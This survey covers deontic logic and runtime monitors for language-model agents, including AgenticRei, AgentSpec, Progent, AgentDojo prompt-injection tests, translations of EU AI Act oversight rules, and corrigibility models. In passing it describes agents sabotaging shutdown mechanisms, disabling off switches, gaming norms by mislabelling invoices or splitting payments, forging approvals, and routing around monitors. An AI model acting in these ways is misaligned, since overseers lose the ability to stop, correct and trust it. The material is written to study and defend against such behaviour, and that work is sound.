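Under the first rule, a pause message has no effect if its sender lacks the power to pause. When the agent breaks the ban on payments, the third rule creates a fallback duty to notify the operator. In the version of the calculus that Artikis and colleagues use, a fact does not yet hold when an event initiates it, but still holds when an event terminates it. The fourth rule depends on this. The deadline ends the duty to notify at second 45, but the duty still holds at that moment, so the monitor can register the breach.

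Artikis and colleagues tested their approach on a protocol in which a buyer of maps invites explorers to bid for work. In one run, an explorer's bid arrives after the deadline and has no effect, because the explorer no longer has the power to bid. The winner of the contract later fails to report its results on time, and the system records it as sanctioned but attaches no penalty.

They also wrote the protocol in C+, the language that Sergot extended with green and red states. The C+ software could search for faults in advance. For example, it confirmed that no agent ever has a power that it lacks permission to use. Their Prolog program for the event calculus was fast enough to run alongside the agents, but the C+ software was not, mainly because it had to recompile the specification whenever details such as the membership changed.

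### Why blocking cannot enforce a duty to act

If the monitor had been between the agent and the bank, it could have blocked the €8,000 payment at second 25. But it could not have prevented the violation at second 45, which was a failure to notify the operator. A monitor that only blocks can remove events from a run but cannot add a missing notice.

*Regimentation* is Jones and Sergot's term for designing a system so that agents cannot break a rule. Artikis and colleagues describe two ways to regiment an auction. The software can stop forbidden bids from being sent, or the rules can make them invalid so that they have no effect. Similarly, a bank could refuse to treat a message from a paused agent as a payment order. Artikis and colleagues think opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited, so a system also needs sanctions.

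*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) sorts events by what an enforcement program can do about them. An event is *observable* if the system reports it to the program, *suppressable* if the program can prevent it, and *causable* if the program can make it happen. A ban is enforceable if the forbidden act is suppressable. By the same reasoning, a duty to act is enforceable if the required act is causable. If the monitor can send messages, it could itself notify the operator just before second 45, but it could not give the agent's real reason for paying the invoice.

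A monitor can still use blocking to give the agent an incentive to fulfil its duty. It could refuse all further payments until the agent has notified the operator, which makes the duty a condition for later payments. But this gives no incentive to an agent that has already made its last payment. Blocking every action except the notice would work only if the agent had to act at each step, and most agents can simply stop.

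A monitor can also block too much. One that refused every payment would prevent all payments during a pause, but it would also stop legitimate ones. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) therefore requires enforcement to be not only *sound*, meaning that it ensures the rule holds, but also *transparent*, meaning that it leaves alone any system that already obeys the rule.

*On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) describes a programming language for norms that combines blocking with sanctions. In its railway example, a passenger on the platform without a ticket violates a norm and receives a €25 fine, but the program makes it impossible to board the train without a ticket. Before each action, the program computes the state that would result and blocks the action if a regimentation rule forbids that state. Otherwise,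 it carries out the action, derives any violations and applies the sanctions.

The program guarantees that nobody boards without a ticket, but not that every violation leads to a sanction, because a sanction can itself cause a new violation. Freezing the agent's account after one breach, for example, might make the next invoice late. Aştefănoaei and colleagues also distinguish systems that check the norms after every action from systems where the monitor runs separately. With a separate monitor, the company has to give it enough computing time to catch up, or a forbidden payment may be found long after it was made.

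### Looking ahead and seeing too little

Some violations become unavoidable before they happen. Suppose the agent has to file a report by second 60, filing takes 20 seconds, and a payment takes 10. At second 35 the agent wants to make another payment. The payment itself breaks no rule, but it would end at second 45, too late to file the report on time. A monitor that looked 30 seconds ahead could refuse the payment, but it could not make the agent file the report.

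In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues study *guards*, which restrict an agent's next actions depending on what has happened so far. They show that guards cannot enforce every norm, even with unlimited computing power for reasoning about the future, and analyse which norms a guard can enforce if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

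A monitor may also be unable to observe whether someone has complied with a norm. *Norm approximation for imperfect monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) considers replacing such a norm with an approximation. For example, the payments monitor cannot detect whether the approver has read a notice. It could check whether the mail server delivered the notice, but would then miss cases where he never opened it. If it required him to click a button, it would report a violation whenever he read the notice but forgot to click. For a payment of €24,000, a false alarm is probably better than a missed violation.

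Observation also takes time and money. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado describes a monitor that chooses which resources to deploy and uses incomplete information to check compliance. A company could do the same by watching large payments closely and sampling the small ones, but some small violations would go unrecorded.

### eFLINT and supervisors for learning agents

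eFLINT, the programming language that separates power from permission, can also track norms as events occur. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) explains that an eFLINT program has two parts. The specification declares types of facts, duties, events and actions, and the scenario lists the events and actions that take place. Other software can trigger these actions, according to *Automating Compliance in Government Organisations using eFLINT* (2024), so the payment system could supply the scenario as it runs. An action can give or remove duties and permissions, and the program shows where any violation occurs. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* lists auditing and simulation among its other uses.

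Software based on eFLINT does not always support the whole language. The 2025 data-processing system controls who may access personal data but does not implement duties. A company choosing such software should check which parts of eFLINT the software supports.

Other supervisors work while an agent is still learning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a design by Neufeld in which the agent learns by trial and error. The environment labels each state the agent visits, and a supervisor uses the labels to check whether the agent has broken a norm. The agent learns to do its task while putting compliance first. Alcaraz's own system uses arguments from several stakeholders to decide whether a norm applies in a given situation.

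Training could in principle teach an agent to fulfil duties to act, which blocking cannot do. But the agent may instead learn to exploit the norms, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. For example, if urgent invoices are exempt from the ban on payments during a pause, an agent that can label invoices might learn to label all of them urgent. A monitor that relied on the labels would detect no violation, so someone other than the agent should decide what is urgent.

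### How AgenticRei works

AgenticRei, which Joshi and colleagues presented in June 2026, is a prototype that applies deontic rules to agents built on language models. It checks each tool call, and each message to another agent, outside the language model:

1. *Extract*: the software intercepts the action and describes it by its subject, action and resource, for example (payments agent, pay, invoice 17). It discards any credentials whose issuer the policy does not trust.
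2. *Evaluate*: a policy engine looks up the rules that apply and returns a verdict of "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", along with any duties that come with a permission. An error, a timeout or a missing rule leads to default-deny.
3. *Apply*: the software lets a permitted action go ahead and adds the text of any duties to the result that the agent receives. Otherwise it refuses the action and returns an explanation.

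Default-deny after an error is sensible for payments. It could be dangerous for oversight if a supervising agent sends its stop orders through the same system, because a fault in the policy engine would then block them. The company should give stop orders a separate route.

In one example, an agent may install software on a company's computers but must then notify the chief information security officer. The duty arises because the installation was permitted. A separate component registers the duty with a deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses the deadline. AgenticRei therefore guarantees that it will issue the duty but not that the agent will fulfil it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is the same limit on blocking as before.

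A policy can also contain *dispensations*, which waive a duty in particular circumstances. For example, a payments agent must report certain transactions to the US financial authorities within 15 days, but a dispensation releases it from this duty if the other party is legally exempt. The dispensation does not permit a payment that was otherwise forbidden.

In this policy, a treasury officer's approval overrides the ban on high-value payments, but the only permission to pay requires that approval whatever the amount. Under default-deny, the agent therefore could not pay even a €400 invoice without the officer's approval. The reporting duty is attached to the same permission, so it would apply to approved payments of any size unless the other party was exempt. A company would need to add a permission for ordinary payments and limit the reporting duty to large ones. This is easy to fix, but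 it shows why a policy needs testing even when each rule looks right.

AgenticRei is fast enough to check actions as they happen. On a single computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including the lookup of any duties. The database query took less than a millisecond, and most of the rest was communication between programs.

Several parts of the prototype are unfinished. It matches only the name of a credential's issuer and does not check a cryptographic signature, so the tests simulate this part of the security. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting the system to software that companies use to run agents. The prototype also cannot yet search a policy for conflicts in advance. Its log identifies the policy version behind each decision, but someone with access could alter the log without leaving a trace.

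Another open question is what counts as proof that an agent has fulfilled a duty. Joshi and colleagues propose that the recipient issue a signed receipt, so the security officer's system would confirm that the notice had arrived. This would be much better than relying on the agent's own report.

Five example policies support the claims about the language, but there is no test of the system on a benchmark or with a working agent. The examples show that the language can express these rules, but not how often companies would write them correctly or how often agents would fulfil their duties.

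### Duties in Rego and Cedar

Joshi and colleagues argue that widely used policy languages, such as Cedar and Rego (the language of the authorisation engine Open Policy Agent), cannot express duties of this kind. They are right that neither language has a built-in construct for obligations. As they point out, a policy writer could add a separate rule that checks whether an earlier event, such as a log entry, has occurred. Such a rule can block the next action if the entry is missing, but it does not create a duty to make the entry.

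However, the stronger claim that such duties are inexpressible goes too far, at least for Rego. A Rego policy can return structured data as well as a yes or no, so it could return "allow" with a list of duties and deadlines. Other software would then have to pass the duties to the agent and track them. AgenticRei also uses a separate component for this, so the two differ mainly in convenience and shared meaning. Cedar returns a decision and the policies that led to it, so the surrounding software would have to record which duties belong to which policy.

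XACML has obligations, although Joshi and colleagues group it in their paper's summary with languages that only permit and prohibit. Later in the paper, they describe these obligations as instructions to the program that enforces the decision. That program might have to write a log entry, for example, but XACML does not track whether an agent fulfils a duty by a deadline.

### Checking place, history and content together

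In a larger evaluation published in October 2026, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built three monitors for agents that plan medical evacuations and supply convoys. One checks whether vehicles and records go only where they are allowed, another checks whether the necessary approvals came first and in time, and the third checks what documents contain. Many violations involve more than one of these checks. For example, an aircraft may display a medical marking and may carry supplies, but it must not cross the front line with ammunition on board while displaying the marking.

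All three monitors read the same stream of events. Before the agent takes an action, the software applies the action to a copy of the simulated world, collects the verdicts and cancels the action if necessary. The possible verdicts are "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" and "violated", and the worst one overrides the others. The "presumably" verdicts come from less reliable checks, such as a search for suspicious words in a document. The table shows the results for nine harmful and nine harmless runs of the evacuation agent.

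| Monitoring | Harmful runs that succeeded | Harmless runs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| the best pair, place and content | 33% | 0% |
| all three, blocking definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| all three, blocking presumed violations too | 0% | 0% |
| a check of each call without its history | 67% | 33% |

Nine runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, so Kekatos and colleagues also generated 400 scenarios for each kind of mission. The three monitors together missed no violations and refused no harmless runs, which puts the true rate of missed violations below about 2% for scenarios of this kind. The scenarios also revealed a software error that the original tests had missed. The software had been refusing harmless runs because two rules looked up the same approval in different ways.

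In a further test, a simple planner that ignored the rules tried to deliver a patient's record in 400 episodes. It reached a forbidden state in 77% of them without the monitors and in none with them. Successful deliveries fell from 100% to 85% with the monitors. The planner gave up in the other 60 episodes, where no permitted destination was within reach. The monitors took about five microseconds per event, excluding network and language model time.

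A small test also used a language model as the planner. The model had only three billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. With harmful instructions inserted into its input, it reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitors and in none of 12 with them. But the monitors also blocked an average of 4.6 calls per episode when there were no harmful instructions, so they could slow down ordinary work.

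The results are good evidence that a monitor should remember earlier events. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack, because the researchers designed the scenarios around their own rules. The supply missions were deliberate copies of the evacuation missions, so the matching results show that the system transfers easily to a new subject, but they are not a second independent test.

Kekatos and colleagues fixed two faults discovered late in the project and repeated their measurements. Some tools could produce a forbidden effect without passing through the relevant check, and the agent could supply an approval that it was supposed to obtain from someone else. In the payments example, therefore, every route to the bank must pass through the monitor, and only the approver may create the approval.

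The system cannot express duties about the future. It can require an approval before the agent sends a record, but not that a patient reach a hospital. Adding such duties would complicate the verdicts, because an unfulfilled duty is neither satisfied nor violated while there is still time to fulfil it.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on recorded runs instead of simulations. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions meant to mislead them. The monitors applied five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting data or paying someone. The rules detected 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but they also raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs, including 79.2% of those in the banking tasks.

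The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor treated every payment as unapproved and in effect only detected payments. More specific rules, such as one about where the payee's details came from, did better when the recordings contained the necessary information. An attacker could defeat a simple version of that rule by planting a line of text. The researchers fixed this by tying each detail to the lookup that produced it. Before buying a sophisticated monitor, a company should therefore make sure its records show who approved what and when.

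### Duties, powers and fallback duties in other tools

Most monitors for language-model agents use simpler rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the software can check whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user for confirmation. The other responses are to stop the agent, to have the language model re-examine its plan, and to perform a specified action.

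AgentSpec can cause events as well as suppress them. For example, a rule could run when the agent finishes its task, check whether the agent paid anyone during a pause without telling the operator, and if so, send her a notice. This resembles a fallback duty, except that the monitor sends the notice and nothing records that the agent owed her one.

In tests with a household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Handwritten AgentSpec rules prevented traffic violations in all eight driving scenarios. Rules written by a language model did so in five of the eight, so people should still review them.

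*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) limits what an agent may do to what its current task requires. A language model writes a list of allowed and forbidden tool calls and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each change would allow anything new. If so, the user must approve it. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The test assumed a careless user who approved every change, so most of the protection came from the rules themselves.

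A company can add permanent rules that take priority over the rules for each task. Shi and colleagues state that the agent can then never do more than the permanent rules allow. But in their procedure, calls that the permanent rules do not mention pass to the task's rules, which may allow them. The guarantee covers only what the permanent rules explicitly forbid, so the company should use them to forbid the agent from deleting its logs or changing the list of safety officers.

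The table compares the tools by whether they can express a duty to act, a power and a fallback duty.

| Tool | Duty to act | Power | Fallback duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRei | yes, if it follows from a permitted action | partly: a named authority's credential can lift a ban | no, but a missed duty triggers an alert |
| AgentSpec | partly: the monitor can perform the missing act | partly: the user can allow or stop a proposed action | partly: the monitor can react to an earlier breach |
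| Progent | no | partly: an approver can extend what the agent may do | no |
| the three combined monitors | no, only conditions on actions | partly: someone else's approval can lift a ban | no |

AgenticRei attaches duties to permissions, which makes fallback duties awkward to express. The system blocks forbidden actions, so a forbidden payment never has a permission that could carry a duty. If the agent gets around the block, the policy contains no further instructions for it, as with a specification made up only of hard constraints. The event calculus handles this better because any event, even a forbidden one, can create a duty.

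*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a tool for in-car assistants that examines the agent's draft plan, estimates the situation after the proposed actions, and works out which further actions the policy still requires. If the payments agent's draft included a large payment but no notice to the approver, a tool of this kind would return the missing notice for the agent to add. This could catch many forgotten duties before they become violations, though the agent still has to carry out the corrected plan.

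A tool that uses the word "obligation" may still be unable to express duties. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an obligation is a condition that the agent must prove before it may act. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), it is a requirement for sufficiently recent evidence from an acceptable source. An agent can satisfy either kind by doing nothing, which would violate a duty to notify the operator.

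These conditions are still useful for approvals that go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 on its own. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the money is sent, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, an amount that requires senior approval. The monitor therefore has to check the approval again just before payment. The payments agent needs the same check, because a supplier's bank details might change after a payment is approved.

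None of the four tools in the table has a general way to state who may pause the agent, who may take that power away, and who is immune from whose power. A company can work around this by storing *paused* as a fact that the monitor reads before every payment, with a separate access rule for who may change it. The operator's power to pause the agent is then only as secure as that rule, so the monitor should check changes to *paused* the same way it checks payments.

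## Applying the logic to published oversight rules

The payments policy is easy to translate because it is short and has no vague terms. Laws and company codes are harder, since their drafters did not have a logic in mind. The closest precedent for translating such rules comes from self-driving cars. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas put Intel's six Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules into a STIT logic. Intel proposes that there would be no accidents if every car followed these rules.

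### Six rules for self-driving cars

The logic is Horty's, which gives every history a value. An action is *optimal* if no other action gives better results whatever the other cars do. A car ought to see to it that φ if all its optimal actions guarantee φ. This obligation works like Rong and Ding's O_i with "optimal" in place of "allowed", so I use the same notation. D_iφ, "i deliberately sees to it that φ", abbreviates [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ.

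| Rule | Translation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not hit someone from behind | O_car ¬hit | no car can comply once a collision is unavoidable |
| 2. Do not cut in recklessly | O_car G¬reckless | "reckless" has no definition |
| 3. Right of way is given, not taken | O_car(¬go ∨ given) | a skidding car must make the others give way |
| 4. Be careful where visibility is limited | none | too vague |
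| 5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another | none | too vague |
| 6. Do not wait forever for a perfect gap when changing lanes | O_car(¬D_car wait / change) | conflicts with rule 3 |

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the first formula with O_car ¬D_car hit, which requires the car to refrain from deliberately hitting anyone. If a collision is unavoidable, D_car hit is false and the car complies. They add that an engineer should still find out how the car got into that position.

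The problem with rule 3 takes three steps to derive. Here *given* means that all the other cars have given way.

1. The car ought to see to it that it does not go or that the others have given way.
2. It skids on a wet road, so it goes whatever it chooses.
3. It therefore ought to see to it that the others give way, which it cannot control.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas split the rule into two parts. The cars as a group must grant someone the right of way, and each car must never go without it. But the second part seems to have the same flaw, since a car that cannot avoid going would still have a duty to obtain the right of way. The refraining formula from rule 1 would work better here too.

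Rules 3 and 6 also conflict. Under rule 6, a car that wants to change lanes must not deliberately wait until the others give way. So unless waiting is inevitable, each of its optimal actions leaves open a history in which it goes first. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find this counterintuitive but think it harmless as long as the car's later choices avoid that history. But by their definition, rule 3 must hold in every history that an optimal action leaves open. A car set on changing lanes therefore cannot have both duties.

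Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's last finding is that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents deliberately. RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents that involve it, although a car that brakes repeatedly may cause a collision between two cars behind it. They take RSS to allow a car to refrain from refraining from facilitating such a collision. In this logic, that amounts to allowing the car to facilitate it, because D_car¬D_car¬D_carφ is equivalent to D_carφ. The finding depends on treating the absence of a duty as a permission. Intel could reply that it only meant to settle who is to blame, but a programmer who relied on the rules might well read them as a permission.

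### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the first date from 2 August 2026. Annex III covers areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, so a program that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

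The table translates three clauses from the European Commission's *Article 14*. The *provider* supplies the system, the *deployer* uses it, and *supply* means the provider hands the system over in the present step.

| Clause | Formula | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can stop the system, and it halts in a safe state | O_provider(supply → X◇[overseer]X(halted ∧ safe)) | a duty of the provider |
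| Overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output | O_provider(supply → X(output → ◇[overseer]X¬effect)) | a duty of the provider |
| The deployer does not act on a biometric identification until two people have confirmed it | (¬confirmedTwice ∧ ¬exempt) → F(deployer:act) | a prohibition on the deployer |

The first two clauses apply only to the system as the provider delivers it. A formula that covered every later stage would fail in the same way as the first version of rule 1, because the deployer could unplug the stop button and no action by the provider can rule that out.

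Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to stop the system. The formula expresses this as an ability, which is neither a permission nor a power. If the deployer told its staff never to press the button during working hours, the provider would still have done its duty. Permission requires a separate formula, ¬O_overseer¬[overseer]X halted. The clause also doesn't give the overseer an immunity against the deployer, who could assign someone else to the job. Other laws or an employment contract may fill these gaps, but a specification based on Article 14 alone would not.

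Because some effects are irreversible, the overseer must be able to prevent them under the override clause. The system must therefore be designed with a gap between output and effect, as it must for the approver's veto.

The two-person clause needs a list of qualified people. With three, *confirmedTwice* is equivalent to

(c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₃) ∨ (c₂ ∧ c₃),

where c₁ means that the first person has confirmed the identification. With ten people there are 45 pairs. A translator might also assume that the two people must be independent of whoever runs the system. But Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows them to come from the same organisation and to include the system's operator or user. The confirmations must be separate, which could mean two acts or could mean that neither person knows the other's verdict.

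The formula in the table is also weaker than one reading of the clause. Article 14 requires measures that "ensure" that the deployer does not act without confirmation. Taken literally, that is a hard constraint:

(¬confirmedTwice ∧ ¬exempt) → [deployer:act]⊥.

However, the provider may only identify the measures, such as staff instructions, and leave the deployer to carry them out. Instructions cannot make an action impossible. A company should probably write both formulas and decide which one its software must satisfy.

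*Exempt* covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A legislature can therefore change the deployer's duties by changing the law, an ability that Hohfeld calls a power.

### Microsoft's draft code and OpenAI's Model Spec

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models. Microsoft wants it to guide model development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

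OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three levels of control: OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In the table, *task* is what the user asks for, *excluded* means OpenAI or the developer has ruled it out, and *blocked* means every way of finishing the task breaks a rule.

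| Rule | Formula | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: accept shutdown | ended → G F(agent:work) | a duty to stop working |
| Microsoft: accept shutdown | O_agent ¬D_agent X¬◇[officer]X halted | a duty not to disable the off switch |
| Microsoft: fail before working around a rule | O_agent(¬done/blocked) | a duty |
| OpenAI: users direct the work | ¬excluded → ⟨user, ask⟩O(agent:task) | a power of the user |
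| OpenAI: users cannot move the boundaries | excluded → [user, ask]F(agent:task) | an immunity against the user |

"Accept shutdown" needs two formulas because an agent could satisfy either one alone and still defeat the rule's purpose. It could satisfy the first by disabling the officer's console so that no order ever arrived, and the second by leaving the console intact but ignoring a request to stop. The second formula uses the same kind of refraining as the repaired driving rule, so it has the same weakness. The agent cannot violate the formula once the switch no longer works. The formula therefore has to hold from the first moment of the run, and the company should keep a record of any breach.

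The rule about failing a task is hard to formalize. If *blocked* covers only breaches of the policy's wording, the agent could split the €24,000 invoice and finish the task without breaking a rule, although most people would call that working around one. The company can forbid splitting invoices, but it cannot write a formula that lists workarounds nobody has thought of yet.

The new Model Spec also contains a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). To translate it, one has to specify which people count as overseers. A supplier who e-mails the payments agent asking it to stop hardly qualifies. One also has to decide who prevails if a user says "stop" and the developer's instructions say "finish". The developer prevails under the three levels of control, but arguably the user should under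 the principle about stopping. It seems safest to rank stop orders separately, so that an overseer's "stop" prevails over a "continue" from someone at a higher level.

Worked examples can help a translator choose between formulas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so do not teach the reader what to do in difficult cases. Such examples are also of little use to a translator, because several formulas can all give the right verdict on them.

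### What resists translation

Some phrases have no obvious formula. The table lists five from Article 14, with substitutes that a company could write into its own policy.

| Phrase | Difficulty | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| "effectively overseen" | oversight can work more or less well | in monthly drills, the overseer halts the system within five seconds |
| "appropriate and proportionate" | someone has to weigh risks against costs | a named person decides and records the reasons |
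| "properly understand" the system's limits | understanding is a state of mind | the overseer passes a test on known failures |
| "remain aware" of over-reliance | no single act shows it | the overseer catches most of the errors planted in a sample |
| "safe state" | what is safe depends on the system | no payment is half finished, and the logs are intact |

One could also leave such a phrase as a single proposition, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did with "reckless". Software could still find contradictions between the rules, but two parties could agree on every formula and disagree about whether the oversight was effective. The company can settle this with a counts-as rule, under which a particular person's verdict counts as a finding that the oversight is effective. It matters who holds this power, because a provider that judged its own product would have an interest in the verdict.

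A further problem is that Article 14 requires the provider only to enable overseers to understand the system, so the provider can comply by supplying good documentation that nobody reads. Even a logic that represents beliefs, like Engesser and Ciabattoni's, does not solve this, and a test only approximates an overseer's understanding, since the overseer might memorise the answers.

Vagueness also has advantages for a legislator. A five-second limit could be far too long for a program that trades shares and needlessly strict for one that sorts job applications. The word "effectively" covers both, but someone has to decide later what it means in each case.

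### Language models as readers of norms

Translating a long policy by hand is slow, so companies may want language models to do it. Tests of AgentSpec already suggested that people should check the output. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) identify a more specific risk in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, where they asked models whether sentences expressed an obligation, with and without words such as "must" and "ought to".

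One set of sentences described ordinary situations that involve no duty. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o classed 2% of them as obligations in their original form and 98% after the researchers added a modal word. The five other models compared classed at most 4% as obligations before the change and between 54% and 96% after it. "Must" had the strongest effect on these sentences and "have to" the weakest.

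Models also missed duties that were stated without a modal keyword. A second set of sentences described real obligations, such as those that come with a person's role. When these sentences had no modal keyword, GPT-4o recognised only 6% of them as obligations. On a scale from 0 to 5 for obligation, people rated such sentences 3.11 on average, and GPT-4o rated them 0.30. People reacted to the keywords too, but much less strongly.

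Both errors could matter for oversight rules. "The approver reviews all payments over €10,000" states a duty without a modal word, so a model might treat it as a description. Article 14 says the two-person requirement "shall not apply" in certain cases. This removes a prohibition, but a model that reacted to "shall not" might translate it as imposing one.

Part of the bias may come from the main prompt, which asked whether a sentence was "deontic". A linguist might reasonably apply that word to any sentence with "must" in it. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, three models, including GPT-4o, classed almost none of the ordinary sentences as obligations. The keywords also had no consistent effect when models judged whether an obligation still applied in 110 stories where someone was unable to fulfil it. All the models are much weaker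 than those of late 2026, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

Giving models two positive and two negative examples and telling them to explain their answers reduced the bias. The average share of ordinary sentences they classed as obligations fell from 88% to 28%, while they still recognised 95% of the real ones. A company could use the same method and then test the formulas on cases with known answers. These should include rules with no modal word and sentences where a modal word creates no duty.

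### Whether the agent has a reason to comply

Even a perfect translation of the rules into deontic logic would only state what an agent ought to do, without giving the agent a reason to do it. This objection comes from *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., Palisade Research, 2025) reported that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even after explicit instructions not to interfere with it.

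*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) described the underlying difficulty, now usually called the *shutdown problem*. Suppose the payments agent values a finished run at 10 and a halted one at 0. There is a 50% chance that the safety officer will press the stop button, and disabling the button reduces the value the agent receives by 1. The agent can expect 5 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it. If the value of a halted run is raised to 20, the agent instead has a reason to provoke her into pressing the button. Setting both values to 10 makes the agent indifferent to whether she presses it, but then the agent has no reason to use any resources to repair a broken button or to make sure that its helper programs obey the button too.

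*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, gives the agent a reason to defer by making it unsure what people want. Suppose a payment has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 40% chance of costing it 20. The agent can pay now, switch itself off, or wait for the approver to decide.

- Paying now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
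- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, if the approver knows which case it is and stops only the bad payment.

The agent therefore prefers to wait. But if it is certain the payment is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the approver sometimes makes mistakes, waiting may be worse than paying. Garber and colleagues weakened the result further in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025). When the agent and the human each have information the other lacks, the best strategy for both may involve the agent avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational.

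Two other proposals from 2025 change the agent's preferences more directly. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer five correct payments to four in the same time, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent makes decisions without considering how likely it is to be shut down. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five goals in strict order. Deferring to people comes first, keeping the off switch accessible second, and the task last. This resembles Microsoft's ranking, except that the order is part of what the agent maximises rather than only a rule about its behaviour.

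These models mostly have one human and one switch. They leave out whether a press by the user counts or only one by the officer, whether a pause differs from a termination, and what happens when the officer has appointed a deputy. An agent that defers to "the human" still needs to know which messages are valid orders, and deontic action logic can define them. The incentive models supply the agent's motive for obeying those orders. A norm monitor can secure some compliance without that motive, but only for actions that pass through it. The objection also applies less to the people in a specification, since a contract and a salary already give the approver a motive.

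Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic derives a car's duties from its motives, since what the car ought to do follows from the values of its possible histories. Their software checks whether a model of a system with those values has a given duty. An engineer could use it to test a proposed set of goals for the payments agent. If the goals rank finishing the invoices above obeying a stop order, the software will report that the agent has no duty to halt. That result is a useful warning about the goals, but it should not determine what the agent ought to do. The company's policy should impose the duty whatever the agent values, and the engineer should then look for goals under which the agent fulfils it.
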